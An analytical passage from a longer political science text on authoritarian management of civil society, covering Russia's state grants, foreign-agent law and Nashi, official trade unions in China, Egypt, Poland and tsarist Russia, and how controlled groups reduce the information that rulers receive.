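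Tikhonov and Zinder (2025), in *How the Kremlin Has Centralized the Russian Nonprofit Space*, write that human rights work rarely gets any support. Laruelle and Howells, however, list human rights among the best-funded categories of 2017–2019, each of which got between 10 and 13 percent of the money. Both claims could be true if the money in that category goes mostly to groups that do not trouble the authorities, and there is some evidence that it does. Bederson and Semenov (2021), in *Political foundations of state support for civil society*, studied grants for human rights projects in 2017 and 2018. Organizations whose leaders sat on official consultative bodies received larger sums on average, and so did those linked to pro-government organizations such as the All-Russian People's Front, a movement the Kremlin started. Links to the parties in parliament brought a smaller increase, but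 links to the ruling party brought none. Experience also affected grant size.

The finding about the ruling party suggests that the fund does not simply pay party members. The advantage of organizations with seats on consultative bodies is harder to interpret. Officials may be rewarding cooperation, but members of these bodies also learn what officials want to read in an application, and capable organizations may be more likely both to get a seat and to win a large grant.

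Before the first competition in 2017, the fund's director promised that foreign agents could still take part, and some did win, including the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster. But no more than three won in any year between 2017 and 2020, and in recent years foreign agents have not taken part at all. *Putin Signs Law Expanding Criteria for Foreign Agent Designations* (The Moscow Times, 2025) notes that the 2022 revision of the law barred foreign agents from state funding, so their later absence is weak evidence of the fund's own preferences. By then the label had cut organizations off from both foreign and state money.

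The Russia Program counted 136 organizations that signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine and later applied for grants, of which only 30 won. Representatives of the charities called this retaliation, while the fund's director blamed tougher competition. The signatories' 22 percent success rate was no worse than the general rate at the time. But they included established charities that would normally have done much better than average, so the proper comparison is with their own earlier results. One of these charities, the Vera Foundation, which supports hospices, had won every year before it signed, then lost for the first time. This suggests retaliation, but one charity's result is not enough to establish it.

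In 2021 the government began paying for ideology more directly by moving culture grants into a separate Presidential Fund for Cultural Initiatives. Companies and individual entrepreneurs can also apply to it, and every project must fit an official theme. Since the second competition of 2025, applicants have had to cite at least one of 17 "traditional values" from a presidential decree. By the end of 2025 the new fund had awarded almost 500 million dollars, about five times what the old fund spent on culture from 2017 to 2021, according to The Russia Program's *Presidential Foundations*. The largest recipient, a think tank founded to serve Putin's administration, has won every competition it entered. More than 30 percent of the non-profits whose cultural projects the old fund had supported never applied to the new one.

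State grants remain a modest part of Russian charities' funding. In 2022 government grants and subsidies came to 12 billion rubles, while private donors gave NGOs 68 billion. More than half of the socially oriented organizations on the official register have never applied to the Presidential Grants Fund. Foreign money was never widespread either. Even at its peak in 2009, only 7 percent of Russian organizations received any. The foreign-agent label and state grants therefore changed little about where most Russian charities got their money. They mattered much more to the minority that did human rights work or research on sensitive subjects, to which private Russian donors give little.

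### Nashi

The Kremlin's third tool was its own youth movement, Nashi ("Ours"). In late 2004, mass protests in Kyiv, in which student groups were prominent, forced a rerun of Ukraine's rigged presidential election. The protests became known as the Orange Revolution. The following spring, Vasily Yakemenko, who had led the pro-Putin youth group Walking Together, launched Nashi in Moscow under the patronage of Vladislav Surkov, the deputy head of Putin's administration. They wanted to organize young people in support of the government before anyone else could organize them against it.

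Nashi recruited mainly among students, many of them from provincial cities. It offered them training courses, internships, trips to Moscow and a summer camp at Lake Seliger, which drew about 10,000 people in 2007. It also offered the prospect of a career, and its young spokesman, Robert Schlegel, entered parliament that year. Friendly businesses and the state financed the movement. In 2008, for example, one of the bodies distributing presidential grants funded Nashi and its Seliger camp, as well as Young Guard, the ruling party's youth wing.

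In May 2005, the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi brought some 50,000 people to a rally in Moscow for the anniversary of victory in the Second World War. Its activists followed the British ambassador for months after he spoke at an opposition conference in 2006, and they besieged the Estonian embassy in 2007 after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial.

The political scientist Graeme Robertson called pro-Kremlin youth groups "ersatz social movements" in his 2009 article "Managing Society". He argued that the Kremlin had learned from Ukraine that police force was not enough, so it added licensed civil society groups and substitute movements to occupy the space that independent ones might use. The members were real and some were enthusiastic, but they could not choose a goal that the Kremlin opposed. Robertson's later work on protest suggests that these movements also served to keep officials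 and business owners from changing sides. Both watch the streets for signs that a ruler is losing support, and a large loyal crowd is evidence that it is too early to defect.

Attendance at state youth events does not prove loyalty or channelling. The anthropologist Julie Hemment worked with teachers and students at the university in Tver, not far from Seliger, and described state youth projects in *Youth Politics in Putin's Russia* (2015). The organizers had borrowed much of their method from the Western-funded NGOs of the 1990s, including training sessions, volunteering and competitions for project money. Many of the young people she met took part for the contacts, the holiday or the chance to fund an idea of their own, and some were openly ironic about the politics. Her evidence comes mostly from one region.

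Nashi began to decline once the Kremlin needed it less. In early 2008, after Dmitry Medvedev's succession to the presidency was settled, the movement closed most of its regional branches. Yakemenko moved to a government youth agency, which took over the camp. In 2012 hackers published emails that appeared to show Nashi paying for favourable comments and articles online. By then Surkov had left the presidential administration. Yakemenko soon lost his post, and by 2013 little remained of the movement.

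### Whether the movements prevented protest

After the parliamentary election of December 2011, videos of ballot stuffing spread online, and tens of thousands of people gathered on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square on 10 December and again on Sakharov Avenue two weeks later. Nashi had been built mainly to keep the opposition off the streets in such a situation. It brought its own supporters to the centre of Moscow but could not keep the opposition away.

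Nashi's defenders could reply that the movement was already much reduced by 2011, and that Putin survived and won the presidential election in March 2012. A youth movement was also poorly suited to attracting these protesters. A Levada Center survey on Sakharov Avenue found that most of them were over 25 and well educated. They had jobs and would not have been drawn to a summer camp.

The government's next steps are probably the best evidence of how much it trusted its own movements. The police broke up a march on 6 May 2012, and prosecutors charged dozens of participants. Within weeks parliament sharply raised the fines for illegal protest, and in July it passed the foreign-agent law. Faced with a real protest, the Kremlin relied on the courts and the police. It is unknown whether Nashi had discouraged smaller protests between 2005 and 2011. Comparing cities with strong and weak branches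 might help, but the Kremlin presumably built the strongest branches where it expected trouble.

Later organizations recruit at a younger age and have closer ties to the state. Yunarmia, the "Youth Army", began in 2016 under the defence ministry. It takes children from the age of eight, teaches them drill and weapons handling, and claims more than a million members. It did not stop teenagers from protesting either. Journalists remarked on how many school pupils joined the anti-corruption demonstrations that the opposition politician Alexei Navalny called in March 2017.

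On the same day in July 2022, Putin signed the new foreign-agent law and a law creating a national children's movement, later named Movement of the First. The movement works largely through schools and admits children from the age of six, and Putin chairs its supervisory board. It is officially a "public-state" movement and makes little claim to be non-governmental. It resembles a Soviet mass organization more than it does Nashi, and its purpose seems to be giving children a patriotic upbringing more than staging counter-demonstrations.

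Penalties alone could explain why Russia has had few large protests since the spring of 2022. OVD-Info counted 1,434 administrative cases in 2025 for "discrediting" the armed forces, the most common type of political case it recorded.

### Copies of the foreign-agent law

Other governments have copied or adapted the law. Nicaragua adopted a foreign-agents law in 2020, and Kyrgyzstan passed one in 2024 that closely follows the Russian text. Georgia's parliament passed a law on foreign influence in 2024 despite weeks of mass protest, and a harsher one in 2025. Hungary required foreign-funded NGOs to register in 2017, but repealed the requirement in 2021 after the European Union's top court ruled against it. Russian and Georgian officials have defended their laws by pointing to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. That act covers people who work at the direction or request of a foreign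 principal, but Russia's justice ministry has never had to prove such a link.

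## Official trade unions with a legal monopoly

A trade union with a legal monopoly has no competitors, because the law lets workers organize only inside it, whereas Nashi had to attract members with camps and trips to Moscow. Rulers also have more to fear from workers than from students, since a mass strike can halt a large part of the economy. Governments in China, Egypt and communist Poland responded by putting one official federation in charge of organized labour.

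### Schmitter's definition of corporatism

The standard account of such arrangements comes from the political scientist Philippe Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). Schmitter wanted to free the word "corporatism" from its association with fascism so that researchers could use it to compare countries. He defined it as a way of linking organized interests, such as labour or farming, to the state. There are few organizations, only one for each interest, and membership is compulsory. They are hierarchical, cover separate lines of work and do not compete with each other. The state recognizes or licenses them, and sometimes creates them. It gives each a monopoly on speaking for its group in exchange for controls on its choice of leaders and on its demands. The opposite is pluralism, in which any number of voluntary groups compete and the state neither licenses nor controls them.

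This definition fits democratic Sweden as well as Franco's Spain. Schmitter therefore used the origin of each part to distinguish societal corporatism, which grows out of the groups themselves, from state corporatism, which a government imposes.

| Part of the definition | Societal corporatism | State corporatism |
|---|---|---|
| Few organizations | Existing groups keep newcomers out | The government limits the number |
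| One per interest | Rivals merge or lose out | The state eliminates rivals |
| Compulsory membership | Social pressure, or services that people need | Labour code or decree |
| No competition | Voluntary agreements, or entrenched leaders | Constant state arbitration and repression |
| Hierarchy | The organization's own bureaucracy grows | The state centralizes by decree |
| Division by occupation | Groups agree on their territory | Officials draw the categories |
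| State recognition | Groups are strong enough to force it | Officials make it a condition of existing |
| Monopoly | The group wins it | The state concedes it |
| Controls on leaders and demands | Both sides consent | The state imposes them |

Schmitter's examples of societal corporatism included Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and his examples of state corporatism included Portugal, Brazil and Mexico. He thought state corporatism arose where business owners were too weak or divided to meet workers' demands within a liberal democracy, so the state suppressed those demands instead. He called this explanation speculative.

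Philippe Schmitter put the Soviet Union under a "monist" model, separate from corporatism, in which a single party creates and funds organizations, selects their members by ideology and expects them to mobilize support. Scholars often describe China as state corporatist, although its unions answer to a party as Soviet ones did. China's membership rules fit state corporatism better than monism, since almost anyone there who lives mainly on wages may join a union.

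### Benefits in return for controls

Schmitter's phrase "in exchange for" implies a bargain, and Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier examined its terms in *Inducements versus Constraints* (1979). They divided the provisions of labour law into inducements, which help a union as an organization, and constraints, which restrict it. Inducements include official registration, a monopoly, compulsory membership and subsidies, while constraints include rules on strikes and bargaining, controls on leaders and state supervision of union affairs. They scored the laws of twenty Latin American countries for every year from 1901 to 1975.

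In Argentina, unions widely opposed a 1943 law that consisted mostly of constraints. Juan Perón, who was then courting labour from inside a military government, replaced it in 1945 with a law that had about as many constraints but far more inducements, and most of the labour movement accepted it. In Chile, Marxist unions accepted a 1924 law because its benefits would help them organize new industries. The anarchists refused it, partly because they expected the benefits to bring the unions under control.

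Collier and Collier thought the anarchists had a point. A union leader whose income and legal standing come from the state has less need to please the members, so an inducement can also work as a control. *Appendix 12.2*, on the coding of the laws, gives a correlation of 0.84 between the two scales, so governments that gave unions more also tended to restrict them more. A trade of benefits for control would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the length and detail of countries' labour codes.

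### China's single federation

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) had about 300 million members and a million officials in early 2024, which makes it the largest union organization in the world. Its monopoly comes from the *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021), which makes it the single national union organization and requires every new workplace union to get approval from the union above it. Workers have a legal right to form a union, but only inside the federation and under the leadership of the Communist Party.

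Workers at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to use their right to set up a union branch in 2018. They consulted local union officials and said the officials encouraged them. The company then dismissed the organizers, the local federation declared their effort illegal, and police detained them and many of the students who came to support them.

On paper, members elect a workplace union's committee and can remove it. Close relatives of the company's top managers may not stand, and the federation's rules also exclude senior managers and heads of personnel. To protect union officers, the law extends their employment contracts for as long as they hold office. In many private and foreign-owned firms, however, management has picked a middle manager or office clerk as chair, and the higher union has approved the choice.

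This is partly because of how the unions are funded. Employers with a union pay 2 percent of their wage bill towards it, while members pay about 0.5 percent of their wages. Employers also pay the salaries of full-time union officers. The federation therefore has a steady income whether or not workers find it useful, and its officials gain more from signing up companies than from winning over employees.

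Most members know their union through its welfare work. It hands out holiday gifts, helps families in hardship and organizes sports days. The federation also offers legal aid and training. In April 2026 it started a campaign to provide 3 million jobs (Li, 2026, *Nationwide employment initiative launched to create 3 million Jobs*).

China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, though striking is not in itself a crime. During a stoppage, the *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) requires the union to present the workers' demands and also to help the employer restore normal production as soon as possible. The 2008 *Constitution of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions*, in CECC's translation, describes the federation as both a representative of workers and a "social pillar of the state power".

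### The Honda strike in Nanhai

On 17 May 2010, two workers at a Honda transmission factory in Nanhai, a district of the southern city of Foshan, started a strike by pressing the emergency button on an assembly line. Most of the roughly 1,800 workers, many of them student interns on especially low pay, joined. They wanted 800 yuan more a month and union representatives they had chosen themselves. Within about ten days, the shortage of transmissions had stopped Honda's car assembly across China.

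On 31 May some 200 people wearing yellow caps and township union badges came to the factory to get the strikers back to work. Fighting broke out and several strikers were hurt. The union apologized in an open letter the next day, but the strikers had seen it act for the employer. They elected their own bargaining representatives, and a Beijing law professor advised them. The head of Honda's state-owned Chinese partner mediated. In early June the strikers settled for a raise of about 500 yuan a month, roughly a third for regular employees.

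The provincial federation then promised to reform the factory's union, and members elected shop-floor representatives that autumn. In a 2012 article, Chris Chan and Elaine Hui found that higher union officials kept control of the process, the old chairman stayed, and managers dominated the committee. The reform still brought annual wage talks and substantial pay rises. In March 2013 some workers struck again because they thought the union had accepted too little, and the company improved its offer.

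Reform outside the factory went more slowly. Guangdong province drafted a law in 2010 that would have helped workers demand collective bargaining, but shelved it after Hong Kong business groups objected. A weaker version took effect in 2015. At the end of that year, police in Guangdong arrested staff of independent labour groups that had been coaching workers in bargaining.

### Delivery riders and drivers

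The federation now focuses its recruiting on people who work through apps, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. *China's trade unions boost rights and skills for new employment forms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that about 10.74 million of them joined unions in three years. Their share of the workforce depends on how that workforce is defined. *'8천만 플랫폼 노동자 예우' 中 신 고용· 현장 기술자 5.1노동절 집중 포상* (최, 2026) cites a federation survey that counts 84 million people in new forms of employment, which would make the share about 13 percent. *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers* (Global Times, 2026) gives an official estimate of more than 200 million, which would make it about 5 percent.

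Unions have also built 150,000 service stations where workers can rest, charge their phones and use a toilet, and they plan to enrol at least 7.5 million more gig workers by 2030 (Zou, 2026, *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections*). That is a slower pace of enrolment than in the past three years.

The talks with platforms have led Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale to abolish fines for late deliveries and two ride-hailing companies to write the local minimum hourly wage into their agreements with drivers, according to Yicai Global's *China's National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers*. By 10 November 2026, 18 companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers.

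The outcome closely matched the federation's August plan for 18 companies and 25 million workers, so it looks more like an administrative campaign than bargaining that could have failed. Government departments had issued joint guidelines on the talks in March, and the labour ministry published draft rules for platform work in October, so the companies had reasons to agree even without any threat from their workers. Riders who organize on their own run much greater risks. Chen Guojiang, a Beijing courier who ran chat groups for thousands of riders and publicized their complaints, spent almost a year in detention from February 2021.

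### Whether members are better off

Studies of whether Chinese unions raise wages have had mixed results. Yang Yao and Ninghua Zhong (2013) compared 1,268 firms in twelve cities and found that workers in firms with unions had higher hourly wages, shorter hours and better pension coverage. John Budd and colleagues (2014) compared provinces and found that larger union membership was associated with higher productivity but not with higher average wages. Both findings could be right, but the first may not show that unions raise wages, since a successful company may be more likely both to pay well and to set up a union.

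Unions played an active part in 807,000 of the roughly 4.26 million cases that arbitration bodies handled in 2024, or about 19 percent, according to a report to the legislature described in Cheng (2025), *Trade Union Law bolsters protection of labor rights*. The report also criticized unions for lax management of dues and for embezzled assets.

The strongest evidence that the monopoly holds back bargaining comes from factories like Honda's, where workers won by striking against the union's advice and the union became more active only afterwards. Eli Friedman argued in *Insurgency Trap* (2014) that this pattern repeats. Workers do not trust the official union, so its agreements do not settle their grievances. They strike, officials grant concessions, and the state still refuses to allow independent unions, which might make strikes rarer. His evidence comes largely from southern China, where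 strikes were unusually common, and researchers would be unlikely to study a factory where workers were content.

### Egypt's federation and its challengers

Gamal Abdel Nasser's government created a single union federation in Egypt in 1957, now called the Egyptian Trade Union Federation. Later laws placed one union for each sector under the federation. Members, mostly public employees, had access to welfare and retirement funds, which they could lose by leaving their union. Under Mubarak, many of the federation's leaders belonged to the ruling party, and they rarely approved a strike.

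In December 2007 thousands of property tax collectors, who earned far less than colleagues employed directly by the finance ministry, camped outside government offices in Cairo. The official federation opposed them. The collectors won equal pay, which roughly quadrupled their income, and kept their strike committee together afterwards. In 2009 the government accepted the registration papers of their new union, the country's first independent union since 1957. Other independent unions followed, and on 30 January 2011, during the protests against Mubarak, they announced their own federation in Tahrir Square.

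During Tunisia's 2011 protests, local branches of the official national union federation organized demonstrations. During Egypt's protests that year, many members of official unions went on strike, but leaders of the Egyptian federation backed the president.

The independent unions multiplied after Mubarak fell, then lost ground under the military-backed government that took power in 2013. A law of December 2017 formally ended the old federation's monopoly. It also dissolved the independent unions and gave them a short period to register again, with at least 150 members in a workplace, a threshold that parliament later cut to 50. Many could not, while the official federation kept its legal status, so the new rules have largely preserved its monopoly.

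### Poland after Solidarity

Poland's independent union, Solidarity, had around ten million members when the communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. Parliament dissolved Solidarity in October 1982, but the union survived underground with help from the Catholic Church. The government then allowed one new union per workplace and in 1984 joined these into a federation, the OPZZ, which received property the state had confiscated from Solidarity. Several million people joined, often for holiday places and loans, while many Solidarity supporters boycotted it.

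The OPZZ was less obedient than its origins suggested. Its chairman, Alfred Miodowicz, joined the Party's Politburo in 1986, but he also needed the support of members who remembered a better union. The federation opposed price rises, and in 1988 it turned against the government, which soon resigned. That November Miodowicz debated Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, on live television, and most viewers thought Wałęsa won. The OPZZ outlived communism and is still one of Poland's main union federations.

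### Zubatov's police unions and Father Gapon

The best-known failure of a sponsored labour movement happened in tsarist Russia. Sergei Zubatov, who headed the Moscow branch of the secret police, had mixed with revolutionaries as a young man before he became an informer. From questioning arrested workers, he concluded that most wanted better pay and treatment and had little interest in revolution. He reasoned that if the police helped workers get these things, the revolutionaries would lose their audience.

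In 1901 Zubatov set up a mutual aid society for Moscow's metalworkers, and similar societies followed in other trades. The police approved the leaders and let professors give lectures on labour questions. On 19 February 1902, the anniversary of the end of serfdom, some 50,000 workers marched peacefully to the monument to Alexander II in the Kremlin. His agents also backed a Jewish workers' party in Minsk to draw members away from the Bund, a Jewish socialist movement.

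To keep the workers' trust, the societies had to win concessions from employers. In 1902 they supported strikers at a silk mill owned by Jules Goujon, a French manufacturer. Factory owners protested to the finance ministry, which was trying to attract foreign investment, and the government curbed the societies. In Odessa, a strike led by one of Zubatov's organizers became part of a general strike across southern Russia in July 1903. The interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, dismissed Zubatov the following month and banished him from the capital.

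One of Zubatov's projects continued in St Petersburg under Georgy Gapon, a young Orthodox priest he had recruited. The authorities approved the charter of Gapon's Assembly of Russian Factory and Mill Workers in February 1904. It offered tea rooms, a library, concerts, lectures and mutual aid, and the police contributed money. But Gapon persuaded officials to keep police agents away from the meetings, arguing that workers would not come otherwise. He also privately agreed with a small group of worker leaders, some of them former Social Democrats, on a programme that included political freedoms. By the end of 1904 the Assembly had eleven branches and several thousand members.

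In December 1904 the Putilov works, the city's largest factory, dismissed several members of the Assembly, which had to defend them or lose its credibility. When the managers refused to take them back, the Putilov workers struck on 3 January 1905, and within days more than 100,000 people in the city had stopped work. The Assembly's branches became strike headquarters, where speakers read out a petition to the tsar and collected signatures. Its demands included an eight-hour day and higher pay, but also civil liberties and an elected constituent assembly.

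On Sunday 9 January (22 January in the Western calendar), Gapon and tens of thousands of workers walked towards the Winter Palace in several columns, carrying icons and portraits of the tsar. Nicholas II was not at the palace. Troops fired on the columns at the Narva Gate and elsewhere, and later on crowds near the palace. Officials counted 130 dead, and other estimates are much higher. The shootings, known as Bloody Sunday, started the 1905 revolution, and strikes spread across the empire. Gapon fled abroad, then returned and resumed contact with the police. Members of the Socialist Revolutionary Party killed him in 1906.

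Zubatov's sympathizers blamed the failure on the ministers and factory owners who denied his unions any real gains. In Collier and Collier's terms, the government kept the constraints and withheld the inducements. This explanation fits Moscow better than St Petersburg, where officials had also given up the means of control. They had no say in who ran the Assembly's branches and no informants at its leaders' planning meetings. Russia was at war with Japan and discontent was widespread, so workers would probably have gone on strike in 1905 even without Gapon. But so many could act together within a week because they had the halls, branches and trusted speakers of an organization the police had helped to build.

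### Complaints to the International Labour Organization

Complaints to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, offer another way to see whether unions still act for their members. Unions and employers' organizations vote in the ILO alongside governments, and unions can complain to its experts when a government breaks a convention it has ratified. *Critical, co-opted, coerced?*, a working paper by Debre and Koliev, records whether any union complained in each country and year from 1994 to 2023 about each of eight fundamental conventions. It then tests whether complaints became more or less likely while a country was becoming more authoritarian.

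In countries that were already autocracies, the odds of complaints about the two conventions on free association and collective bargaining fell by an estimated 40 percent. Complaints about forced labour and discrimination showed no clear change. In democracies that were sliding towards authoritarian rule, the odds of union complaints across all eight conventions rose by about 27 percent. The International Trade Union Confederation, which represents national unions worldwide, did not complain more often when unions inside autocracies complained less.

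These results are consistent with captured unions keeping quiet, but Debre and Koliev acknowledge that they cannot separate co-optation from self-censorship or outright repression. Complaints could fall because an official federation has replaced the independent one or because the independent one's leaders are in prison. The finding also has little bearing on China, which has never ratified the two conventions on which complaints fell, although it voted in June 2026 for a new ILO convention on platform work (Human Rights Watch, *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises*, 2026). Debre and Koliev plan to study union votes at the ILO's annual conference next, since the voting record would show whether an official union sided with its government.

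## Controlled groups as a source of information for the regime

When unions in an autocracy stop complaining to the International Labour Organization, outsiders cannot tell whether the members are content or afraid. The country's rulers cannot tell either. They want to learn about unpaid wages or a poisoned river before people riot, but those who know about such problems often have good reason to keep quiet.

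### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers cannot judge how much to repress and how much to concede because they do not know how much opposition they face, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Citizens who expect punishment for criticism hide their views, for example by attending compulsory rallies and voting for the only candidate. This is known as preference falsification, and harsher repression gives people more reason to do it. Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and Information*, describes several cases in which trouble surprised communist leaders. In April 1999, for example, 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the leadership compound in Beijing. They had organized by email and online bulletin boards, and the security ministries did not notice in time.

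Martin Dimitrov nevertheless argues that communist regimes can solve the dilemma. He compared China with Bulgaria, relying mainly on internal documents that officials never expected outsiders to read. He found three main channels: the Party, the secret police, and classified reports by journalists. Through all three, leaders learn of discontent without ordinary people finding out how many others are unhappy. Elections, protests and a freer press also reveal discontent, but to everyone, which helps opponents coordinate.

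Dimitrov also separates information that the state extracts, mostly by surveillance, from information that people volunteer. Someone who suspects that a neighbour is an informer may feign loyalty, while a pensioner who writes to demand a missing pension has no reason to lie. In an interview for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), he said that complaints in Eastern Europe fell as the regimes neared collapse, though he had expected them to rise, and that officials at the time saw the fall as a loss of trust. Xi Zhongxun, a senior Chinese official and the father of Xi Jinping, also saw a large number of complaints as a sign of trust.

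Sponsored groups can supplement the regime's three main channels of information because people bring these groups their problems without being asked. For example, workers tell an official union about unpaid wages because they want to be paid.

Information does not guarantee a regime's survival. In the summer of 1989 Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew about widespread unrest and about a plot against him in the Politburo, but he still lost power that November. Dimitrov argues that Zhivkov fell because the economy was too weak to buy people off and too few people were still afraid for selective arrests to work.

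### Consultative authoritarianism in China

*Let Many Civil Societies Bloom* (Teets 2013) is the fullest account of how a regime can learn from organizations. It draws on more than a hundred interviews with Chinese officials, academics and group leaders between 2006 and 2010. Teets argues that local governments lacked the revenue for the schools, health care and pensions they had to provide, while their officials' promotion depended on economic results and social order. Civil society groups offered foreign grants and new ideas at little risk, since an official could close a project that seemed likely to cause unrest.

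Officials also had reason to fear such groups, which had helped bring down governments in the colour revolutions in former Soviet republics. The Arab Spring later renewed the worry. Teets argues that these two lessons produced consultative authoritarianism, in which groups run their own affairs and advise on policy while the state steers them indirectly through grants, training, easier registration and quiet pressure. Unlike Schmitter's state corporatism, this model allows several groups to work in the same field. Her 2014 book, *Civil Society under Authoritarianism*, describes a process in which officials and groups learn about each other's aims and methods.

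Officials could learn what neighbourhoods needed from groups such as Shining Stone in Beijing. It registered as a consulting company in 2002 because it could not register as a civil society group. In 2007 it began a project with a street office, the lowest tier of city government, that oversaw 110,000 registered residents and 20,000 migrant workers. Residents and neighbourhood staff worked out together what each area needed. The group's founder noted that a library was wasted on a rich neighbourhood, where families had books at home, though officials tended to give every area the same services. Later projects included training for domestic workers and cheap dinners for pensioners. Shining Stone was allowed to register as a non-profit in 2009.

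When the aid charity Oxfam tried to bring student volunteers together with migrant workers in Beijing, the education ministry told the city's universities to stop cooperating with it. Oxfam closed the programme for lack of volunteers, though its poverty work continued. Officials avoided a public ban, but they also lost any information they might have gained from the programme about students and migrant workers, two groups that worried them.

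Teets concluded that this system improved government and public satisfaction without leading to democracy. She judged that the registration rules had not substantially limited the growth of civil society. That judgment was reasonable in 2013, but the Party-building campaign and the foreign NGO law came later, and the number of registered organizations has recently been falling.

### A worked example: what silence tells the ruler

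A simple calculation shows why control costs information. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real country.

Suppose 1,000 towns each have one local association, and 30 percent of the towns have a serious problem, such as polluted water. Free associations report a problem in 90 percent of the towns that have one and in 10 percent of the towns that do not. Now suppose the government takes control of the associations, and fear or instructions suppress 80 percent of their reports, true and false alike.

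| | Free associations | Controlled associations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 270 | 54 |
| False alarms | 70 | 14 |
| Silent towns with a problem | 30 | 246 |
| Silent towns without a problem | 630 | 686 |
| Chance of a problem after a report | 79% | 79% |
| Chance of a problem after silence | 4.5% | 26% |

Before hearing any reports, the ruler estimates a 30 percent chance of a problem in any town. If a town's free association is silent, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent (30 of every 660 silent towns have a problem), so the ruler can safely send the inspectors elsewhere. If the association is controlled, silence lowers the chance only to about 26 percent (246 of every 932), which is almost no help. Even under a milder regime that suppresses half of the reports, the chance after silence would still be about 20 percent.

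Each report is as informative as before, but the ruler now hears of 54 real problems instead of 270. If he does not realize how much the associations hold back, he will also treat a silent town as almost certainly safe, when about one in four silent towns has a problem.

Tighter control therefore reduces the information the regime receives, though how much depends on what the control suppresses. An association that says nothing in public but reports candidly to the ministry would keep the ruler informed, which is how Dimitrov's internal channels are meant to work. But the first official to read the report is often the one responsible for the problem. For example, a city environmental bureau that sponsors a river group has little reason to pass on evidence of its own failure.

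The secret police can make up for some of the lost information, though this has drawbacks. Dimitrov estimates that China had a higher density of informants than East Germany, and says China still relies on them because cameras and message monitoring often do not show what people intend.

### Experiments on appeals by individuals

Three well-known experiments are relevant to how Chinese institutions handle public input, but none tests organizations. Two measure how officials respond to individual appeals, and the third measures what individuals think of an official consultation system.

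For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posed as citizens on the web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties and asked for help with Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households. They randomly assigned each county either a plain request or one that added a vague threat of collective action, a threat to complain to higher levels of government, or a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member. They then checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

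About a third of counties answered the plain request. Threatening to appeal to an official's superiors raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, as did threatening collective action, while claiming Party membership made no clear difference. The effect of the first threat supports the point about sponsors, because it suggests that county officials care about what their superiors hear. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly, so some of the answers may have been meant for onlookers.

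Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, studied the "Mayor's Mailbox", an online service for writing to city leaders. In five rounds during 2012 and 2013, they sent 1,225 requests for information about matters such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes, posing as unemployed people, migrant workers, entrepreneurs, recent graduates and others. Officials gave helpful answers to 43 percent, a higher rate than several earlier studies had found among elected representatives in democracies.

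Cities with more industry and services, and cities with more social unrest, responded better to letters. Distelhorst and Hou argue that officials answer because the letters are useful to them and that people who get no answers will stop writing. Their evidence fits this explanation but does not establish officials' motives, since the comparison between cities was not itself an experiment. Questions about benefit rules are also much easier to answer than complaints about a corrupt mayor.

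That difference may explain why Dimitrov is more pessimistic. He told Marquis (2023), in *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, that petitions in China kept falling even after most of them moved online, and he blames the low rate of response. People may get a prompt answer about how to apply for a benefit and still find that nobody will settle their dispute over land. Another possible cause is that rules introduced in 2014 required petition offices to turn away people who skipped the local level.

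In "Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits" (2017), Rory Truex tested how online consultation affects public opinion of the regime. He surveyed Chinese internet users and showed a random subset the national legislature's web portals for commenting on draft laws. Those who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and thought the government more responsive. The gain was confined to less educated people with little access to politics and did not extend to better educated citizens, whom a government might most want to win over by consultation. The experiment measured the effect of learning that the portals existed, so it cannot show how people feel after officials ignore their comments.

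### Russia's Public Chamber and regional councils

Russia formally consults organizations through the Public Chamber, which Putin proposed after the Beslan school siege of September 2004 and which began work in 2006. The president appoints 40 of its members, each regional chamber sends one, and another 43 come from national organizations. The chamber can hold hearings, comment on bills and ask officials for information, but its opinions are not binding.

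In the regions, the governor appoints a third of the local chamber, the legislature appoints another third, and these members choose the rest. Ministries and many regional departments have their own public councils, which give members access to officials. In *The Political Foundations of State Support for the Nonprofit Sector*, Bederson and Semenov (2020) note that autocracies can use NGOs to gather feedback, watch for problems and protest, and sort the sector into loyal and disloyal groups.

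The chamber has been bolder about local officials than about national policy. In 2006 one of its members, the lawyer Anatoly Kucherena, took up the case of homeowners in Yuzhnoye Butovo, on the edge of Moscow, whom the city wanted to evict. A few months earlier, the chamber's first appointees had asked parliament to postpone the bill that became the restrictive 2006 NGO law, but parliament went ahead with it. Such a body can help the Kremlin learn what mayors are doing, even if the Kremlin never takes its advice on national questions.

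Since 2008 each Russian region has had a monitoring commission whose members may visit prisons and detention centres. NGOs nominate the members and the federal Public Chamber appoints them. In January 2018 two members of the St Petersburg commission, Yana Teplitskaya and Ekaterina Kosarevskaya, recorded what looked like electric shock marks on Viktor Filinkov, an antifascist activist whom the security service had arrested. Neither had a seat on the next commission, which took over in 2019.

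In October 2021 Gulagu.net, a prisoners' rights group run from France, published leaked videos of torture and rape at a prison hospital in Saratov. Saratov had a monitoring commission, but the abuse became public because a former prisoner had copied the files. Putin replaced the head of the prison service the following month. The commission's silence had been misleading about conditions inside, although some senior officers may have known about the abuse and preferred not to hear of it officially.

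In 2019, Catherine Owen and Eleanor Bindman called the Russian system "limited pluralism". Officials seek outside expertise, especially on social services, but control who provides it.

### Influence and display

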